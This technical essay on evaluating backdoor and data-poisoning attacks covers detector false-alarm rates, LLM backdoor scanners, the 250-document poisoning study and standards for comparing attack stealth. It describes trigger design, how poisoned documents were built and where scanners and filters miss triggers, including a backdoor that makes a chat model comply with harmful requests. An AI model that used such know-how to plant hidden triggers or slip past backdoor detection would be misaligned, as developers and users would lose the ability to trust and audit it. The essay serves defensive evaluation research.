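Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when poisoned samples are rare. If a share $r$ of the samples are poisoned, the detector catches a share $c$ of them and its false-positive rate is $q$, then the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)q}$$

If a dataset has 100,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned samples with a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 poisoned samples and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Its precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%. For half of the flagged samples to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

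Whether 8% is good enough depends on how the curator uses the list. It is far higher than the 0.1% in the full dataset, and one person could check all 1,089 samples. The curator could also delete them all and lose only 1% of the clean data. But the list would be a poor basis for accusing the people who contributed those samples. It also misses ten poisoned samples, and the curator would have to train a model to find out whether those were enough to plant the backdoor.

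The problem is worse when screening queries at run time, because almost all of them are harmless. If one query in 100,000 carries a trigger, the same detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered query. A developer probably could not block that many users, so they would have to set a stricter threshold, which would lower the detection rate.

### Evidence from model scanning in 2026

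The TrojAI programme provides the broadest evidence on detecting backdoors in finished models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew larger. Analysing the weights was faster and worked best on small models when clean reference models were available. On large models, the signs of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish statistically.

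Reese and colleagues also found that methods developed for images often failed on language and needed a lot of work to adapt. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme focused on finished models, so it provides little evidence about whether a curator would find poisoned samples in a dataset.

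Clean models also complicated the evaluation because some had learned shortcuts that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether finding such a shortcut counts as a false alarm.

Microsoft is developing a scanner that checks openly available language models for backdoors. It announced the research in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), and The Hacker News (2026) reported the company's claim of a low false-positive rate. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

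The scanner first prompts the model to produce text it may have memorised from its poisoned training data. It then searches for recurring strings and checks which ones have unusual effects on the model's attention and output. The search relies on the trigger being consistent, since a shared style may not recur word for word as a fixed phrase will.

An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how the first step can fail. The trigger was a message that expressed obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested only the sampling step on one backdoor, but its variable trigger is the kind the scanner would be expected to miss.

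The false-positive results are weak evidence of low false-positive rates because they come from so few clean models. If a scanner flags none of 13 clean models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%, using a one-sided 95% limit. The detector in *Patronus* (2025) flagged none of 15 clean language models, so its rate could be as high as 18%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

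This uncertainty about the false-positive rate matters when backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and Microsoft's scanner catches 88% of backdoored models, a 1% false-positive rate would mean that about 8% of the models it flags have backdoors. With a 20% false-positive rate, only 0.4% would. The test on 13 clean models is too small to distinguish between these two rates.

Some scanners also have more than two possible verdicts. The forensic tool in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled five out of five clean models "suspicious" and none "backdoored". Its false-positive rate is 0% if only "backdoored" counts as a detection and 100% if "suspicious" counts too.

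Researchers can sometimes find a clear signal when they already know the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers chose those features using fixed triggers they had planted themselves, and someone scanning an unfamiliar model could not do that.

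These scanner tests use models that researchers backdoored themselves, along with a few clean ones. Nobody has a reliable list of which models already in use contain backdoors, so a scanner's detection rate on those models is unknown. Developers could at least measure how often it flags models whose training they fully control. Testing a few hundred such models would give more information about false alarms than all the small tests above.

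## Comparing attacks at equal stealth and reporting the result

A published attack success rate (ASR) describes one trigger at one strength and one poisoning rate. The same attack would usually succeed less often with a fainter trigger or fewer poisoned samples. Two attacks with different success rates may therefore differ mainly in how visible their designers allowed the triggers to be.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, raised this problem early. Earlier papers had tested attacks with triggers of different shapes, sizes and transparency, on different datasets and networks, so nobody could compare the results. Pang and colleagues built a platform that runs eight attacks and 14 defences under common settings and writes every trigger in the same form:

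$$x \oplus r = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \left[(1-\alpha)x + \alpha p\right]$$

The mask $m$ keeps the original pixels where it equals 1. Everywhere else, the attacker mixes in a pattern $p$ at strength $\alpha$. Although $\alpha$ is called the transparency, a higher value makes the pattern more opaque. The attacker may use only triggers from a permitted set, which can restrict their shape, strength and pattern. The limit on visibility is thus part of the attack's definition, and a different limit can give a different result.

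Pang and colleagues found that a one-pixel trigger often succeeded more than 95% of the time, but in their setting the attacker trains the model and hands it over. An attacker who can only poison data must poison more of it if the trigger is small. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measured how much of CIFAR-10 an attacker must poison before the backdoor reaches about half its maximum effect. They found that it took 0.006% of the training set, or three images, with a large pattern covering 5% of each picture, and 0.194%, or 97 images, with a single pixel.

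### One attack under several limits

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, show the trade-off more directly, because they tested one attack under several visibility limits. IU plants 1,000 triggers in an image classifier, one for each class of the ImageNet-1K photograph collection. A generator network produces the triggers as noise. Its training rewards triggers that make a clean classifier choose the target class, and it penalises a PSNR below a limit $p$:

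$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} = \max(0,\; p - \text{PSNR})$$

The penalty is zero once the PSNR reaches $p$, so training does not push the generator to make the trigger any fainter. With $p$ set to 28, 30, 32 and 34 dB, the measured PSNRs were 28.7, 30.0, 32.4 and 34.1 dB. Researchers who use such a penalty therefore largely choose the visibility they report.

Attack success was high at 28 dB and fell at 32 and 34 dB. Some loss is unsurprising, because a limit of 34 dB allows a quarter of the squared error allowed at 28 dB. Lin and colleagues used 30 dB for their main experiments because most earlier "invisible" attacks had PSNRs between 26 and 34 dB. Success changes noticeably within that range, so two papers could both choose limits from it and reach different conclusions about the same attack.

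The evaluator also has to choose which measure to hold equal. Lin and colleagues compared IU with Univ, an earlier attack of the same kind with a more visible trigger.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.3 | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, limit of 28 dB | 28.7 | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, limit of 30 dB | 30.0 | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, limit of 34 dB | 34.1 | 0.906 | 0.191 |

With the 28 dB limit, IU beats Univ by more than 9 dB on PSNR but does slightly worse on SSIM and LPIPS. If the limit were instead an LPIPS below 0.3, Univ would pass and this version of IU would fail. Anyone claiming that two attacks are equally stealthy should name the measure and ideally check whether the ranking holds on a second one.

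### Curves instead of single points

The poisoning rate can change a comparison just as much. The next table gives success rates for IU and Univ on ResNet-18.

| Poisoned images per class | Share of training set | Univ | IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 0.62% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 11 | 0.86% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

Someone who tested only the highest rate would conclude that the attacks are equally effective, while testing only the lowest would lead them to conclude that Univ doesn't work.

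A better method is to plot success against visibility, with a separate line for each number of poisoned samples. Evaluators can then fix a visibility limit and a number of poisoned samples and compare success rates. They can also fix a success rate, such as 90%, and compare how many poisoned samples each attack needs at a given visibility. The second comparison is often more informative, because many attacks reach nearly 100% success once the attacker poisons enough data.

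The full plot is sometimes unnecessary. With the 30 dB limit, IU is less visible than Univ on all three measures and at least as successful at every poisoning rate, so it is the better attack however one weighs visibility against success. If one attack is both more visible and more successful, the evaluator has to weaken its trigger, retrain the model and measure again. Testing three trigger strengths, three poisoning rates and three random seeds would mean training 27 models per attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a small CIFAR-10 model in eight to ten minutes, so 27 would take about four hours on one graphics processor.

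Each plot also needs to name the victim's network. With two poisoned images per class, IU succeeded 79.4% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 5.1% on a vision transformer.

Quoting the best value for each metric separately can describe a result that no experiment produced. The abstract of *IU* reports a success rate of up to 91.3% "under poisoning rates as low as 0.16%", but the measured success rate at 0.16% was 72.0% on ResNet-18. The 91.3% figure matches the success rate before defence in the paper's backdoor-removal tests, which used 0.62% poisoning, so the abstract may have combined two settings.

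### What the 250-document result establishes

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each configuration three times, making 72 models.

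The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise above 50 as a success. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The 94% or 99% success rate of an image attack is a share of triggered inputs, so it can't be compared directly with a rise in perplexity.

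Both the trigger and the poisoned text were easy to notice for anyone who read the documents. The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. One example in Anthropic's account starts with a sentence about phosphate uptake in plant cells and then turns into a jumble of words and symbols from several languages.

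A perplexity filter should also flag the poisoned documents. They averaged 1,680 tokens, of which perhaps 125 were the ordinary opening, so more than nine-tenths of a typical document was gibberish. These documents had little ordinary text to dilute the gibberish, whereas a long review can dilute a rare word such as "cf".

The poisoned documents were hidden only by their rarity. If the largest model's 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, about one document in a million would be poisoned, and a person would have to read roughly three million at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. The poisoned documents also become rarer as the dataset grows, with no change to the trigger. But a filter can check every document, and its operator could tolerate some false alarms. Discarding the strangest 0.1% would remove 260,000 documents and little useful text. It might also remove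 most of the poison, but the web contains many corrupted files and a lot of spam, so this would need testing.

Souly and colleagues left data filtering for future work, and their experiment begins after the poisoned documents have entered the training set. It gives good evidence that, once there, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the data for a simple backdoor. The two smaller models gave similar results when trained on half or double the usual amount of clean text. A different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

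So did a backdoor that made a chat model comply with harmful requests, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They added this backdoor by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Its poisoned samples would be easy to find for another reason: the dataset contained one refusal for every poisoned answer, so a curator who searched for harmful questions would see that half of them had been answered.

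The 250-document result may not hold for inconspicuous documents. Hiding the trigger raised the number of poisoned samples in the CIFAR-10 comparison from three to 97, and hiding one in text may also require more samples. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data and whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

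### Whether visibility matters when nobody looks

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave stealth out when they compare attacks. They argue that it depends on the task and the attacker's goal, and that its different forms have no common scale. An attack with an invisible trigger and an attack with correct labels are both stealthy, but neither is stealthier than the other in any general sense. Every poisoning attacker has to control some share of the training data, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare attacks by the share needed to make the backdoor work.

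Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's setting suggests a stronger argument for testing bold triggers. They consider developers who train on data from many users and are unwilling to rebuild their systems around a defence. If nobody inspects that data, a faint trigger gives the attacker no advantage during training. The attacker might as well use a bold one, which needs less poison, so an evaluator who tests only faint triggers will overestimate how much data the attacker has to control. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's audit uses a deliberately large trigger to estimate the least poison that any realistic attack could need.

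People and programs inspect many datasets. The three-image attack on CIFAR-10 uses a pattern that anyone looking at the poisoned images would see. If a curator would reject those images, the attacker needs a subtler trigger and perhaps 97 images, so the three-image figure exaggerates the danger.

Which argument applies depends on the data:

- In federated learning, people's phones train the model on their own data and send back only the updated weights. The developer never sees the data, so the visibility of the training trigger hardly matters.
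- For web-scale text, automatic filters check far more documents than people do. An evaluator should measure whether the filters catch the poison and give less weight to tests with human readers.
- For a few thousand medical images or fine-tuning examples, a person can look at every one. Visibility to people matters there, and so do wrong labels.

Even if nobody inspects the data before training, a visible trigger can work against the attacker later. Anthropic points out that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples first, while the defender can examine both the data and the model afterwards. If a user reported that a strange word made a model write gibberish, the developer could search the stored training data for that word and find all 250 poisoned documents. A visible trigger that enters through uninspected training data also still has to get past any filter or person checking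 the model's inputs when it is in use.

### Failed attacks that look stealthy

Lowering the strength or the poisoning rate until an attack becomes hard to detect can also stop it working. Adap-Patch was one example on Imagenette, and BppAttack with 0.3% of the training set poisoned was another. Of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues ran on that dataset, BppAttack at this rate shifted the network's features the least, with a discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance of 0.040, compared with 1.49 for the BadNets patch at the same poisoning rate. It also had the smallest trigger-activated change (TAC).

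But BppAttack's ASR was 1.02%. The model classified 88.3% of clean images correctly, so its errors would average 1.3% for each of the nine wrong classes. An ASR of 1.02% is what one would expect if the trigger had no effect.

With 5% of the data poisoned, the same attack succeeded 73.6% of the time and its feature distance rose to 1.34. Reporting "success up to 73.6% and a feature shift as low as 0.040" would be misleading, because no single model had both.

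Not every measure falls when an attack fails. The failed attack had a silhouette score of 0.227, close to the 0.260 for BadNets, which succeeded 86.7% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't recognise a failed attack from the stealth scores alone.

One remedy is to set a minimum ASR before comparing footprints. Tajalli and colleagues repeated their rankings with minimums of 60% and 80%, which excluded 15 and 25 of their 76 configurations, respectively. The excluded runs should still be reported as failures, because they show how much poison the attack needs. Leaving them out would make the attack look more reliable than it is.

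### Subtracting what a clean model does

A trigger can also change the answer of a model that has no backdoor, which is a particular problem with attacks that rewrite text. Rewriting a negative film review in Biblical English may blur its meaning enough that an ordinary classifier calls it positive. The rewrite may even make the review positive, in which case the classifier's answer is correct. Human readers rejected most of the labels that one rewriting attack had kept from the original texts.

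Suppose a backdoored classifier gives the attacker's label to 90% of rewritten reviews, but a classifier trained on clean data gives the same label to 35% of them. Poisoning then adds 90 − 35 = 55 percentage points. If a second attack has an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%, and a clean classifier gives the attacker's label to 5% of its rewritten reviews, poisoning adds 75 points, more than in the first attack despite the lower ASR.

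Evaluators should report the rates for both the clean and backdoored models, as well as the difference. If the clean model's rate is 35%, an attack can add at most 65 points, so a gain of 55 points is about 85% of the maximum. The two models should have the same architecture and training settings, and the evaluator should test both on the same triggered inputs.

If a language model wrote the triggered texts, the backdoored model may have learned to recognise machine-written prose in general. The evaluator can test this by having the same language model paraphrase other texts without the trigger style and checking whether the backdoored model also gives these the attacker's label.

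Image attacks need the same correction when the attacker designs the trigger to fool a clean classifier. IU's generator makes its triggers this way, using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and the main victim is another ResNet-18 trained on a poisoned version of ImageNet. Some of the triggers might therefore work without any poisoning. The main results give success rates only for poisoned models, so they don't show how much of the 72.0% success with two images per class came from the backdoor.

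Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure an attack's success rate on a model trained without poisoning, since such a model may give the attacker's label by mistake. They define the attack's threshold as the midpoint between its lowest and highest success rates, but their formula halves the difference. If success ranges from 10% to 100%, the midpoint is 55% and the formula gives 45%. The two agree only when the lowest rate, that of the clean model, is zero, so anyone using this threshold should state which version they use.

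### A worked report on two attacks

Blend and BppAttack have the same ASR on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisons 5% of the training set. The measurements below come from Tajalli and colleagues, who used ResNet18 for both attacks.

| | Blend | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 2,500 of 50,000 | 2,500 of 50,000 |
| Clean accuracy (clean model: 94.7%) | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| ASR | 99.8% | 99.8% |
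| PSNR | 21.0 dB | 40.5 dB |
| LPIPS | 0.0483 | 0.0002 |
| Silhouette score | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| Discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance | 2.05 | 1.91 |
| Highest channel bound, UCLC (clean model: 6.09) | 6.49 | 9.42 |
| TAC | 3.05 | 8.50 |
| TUP | 3.68 | 21.0 |
| ASR with less poison | 94.8% with 150 images | 69.5% with 1,000 images |

The two attacks have practically identical ASR and clean accuracy. BppAttack changes the image much less, with a mean squared error about one-ninetieth of Blend's. The attacks score almost the same on the feature measures, and which one has the larger footprint depends on the measure used. Blend is stealthier on all the parameter measures.

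TUP, short for TAC–UCLC Product, combines how strongly a channel responds to the trigger with how much influence it has on the output. For each channel $j$ in the last convolutional layer, the evaluator measures the average change in activity when the trigger is added, first in the backdoored model and then in a clean one. The ratio is

$$R_j = \frac{\text{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\text{TAC}_j^{\text{clean}}} \qquad \text{TUP}_j = R_j \cdot \text{UCLC}_j$$

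where $\text{UCLC}_j$ is the channel's amplification bound. The reported TUP is the average over channels.

Suppose the trigger changes a channel's activity by 6 in the backdoored model and by 2 in the clean one, and the channel's bound is 4. The ratio is 3, so the TUP is 3 × 4 = 12. A channel with the same bound but the same response in both models would have a TUP of only 4, because it is influential but has no special response to the trigger. A channel with a ratio of 3 and a bound of 0.5 would have a TUP of only 1.5, because its response can hardly affect the output.

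Dividing by the clean model's response is meant to prevent a large trigger from scoring high merely because it changes the image a lot, but it can favour large triggers over faint ones. This effect cannot fully explain BppAttack's score, because its TAC, which involves no division, is also 2.8 times Blend's.

A TUP of 3.68 is hard to interpret alone because a model without a backdoor would not score zero. A second clean model would have ratios near 1 and a TUP near the average channel bound, so the evaluator should report the clean model's TUP as a baseline. Averaging over channels can also hide a backdoor in a single channel. DFBA builds this kind of backdoor, and its TUP on CIFAR-10 is only 10.2, half of BppAttack's, although its TAC is 413.

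Blend's UCLC of 6.49 is close to the clean model's 6.09, and with 150 poisoned images it was 5.76, below the clean value. UCLC therefore gives no clear sign of Blend's backdoor. BppAttack's 9.42 is much further from the clean value, but a single clean value doesn't show how much UCLC varies between clean models.

The last row of the table shows that Blend succeeded more often with 150 poisoned images than BppAttack did with 1,000. BppAttack's fainter trigger needs more poisoned images, but this doesn't affect the ASR at 5% poisoning, where both attacks have more than enough data and tie at 99.8%.

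The two attacks also differ greatly in visibility. To match BppAttack's PSNR, Blend's overlay would have to be about nine times fainter, which would reduce its largest pixel change from 0.191 to about 0.02, or five steps out of 255. Blend might fail at that strength or need many more poisoned images. The comparison doesn't include a run at that strength, so it can't show which attack would be more effective at equal visibility.

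BppAttack is stealthier than Blend against someone who compares images with their originals, but less stealthy against an auditor who has the weights, the trigger and a clean reference model. A curator might catch both. If the attacker takes the poisoned images from other classes and relabels them, as these attacks usually do, about a third of the images in the target class would be mislabeled. Ten random images from that class would include at least one mislabeled image about 98% of the time, regardless of the PSNR.

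### What a report must state

Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting the threat model, the poisoning rate, clean accuracy and ASR together with measurements from the input, the features and the parameters. With the corrections above, a report on a poisoning attack should state:

- what the attacker can do (add samples, change labels or control the training) and which inspector the attack is supposed to evade
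- the number of poisoned samples, their share of the data and the denominator of that share
- the dataset, image resolution or text length, model architecture, training settings and number of random seeds
- the trigger's settings in training and at test time, with examples at a realistic size (Lin and colleagues added enlarged images because a small print could make any trigger look invisible)
- clean accuracy beside that of a clean model, and the ASR beside the clean model's rate on the same triggered inputs
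- at least one pixel-level and one perceptual measure for images, or perplexity beside that of ordinary text from the same source, plus the shares of triggered and clean samples that human viewers or readers flagged if the report claims that people miss the trigger
- how often parts of the trigger activate the backdoor, and whether one input's trigger works on another
- feature and parameter measurements from the same trained models as the ASR, with clean-model baselines where they exist
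- detection rates at a stated false-positive rate
- success at several trigger strengths and poisoning rates, including the runs that failed
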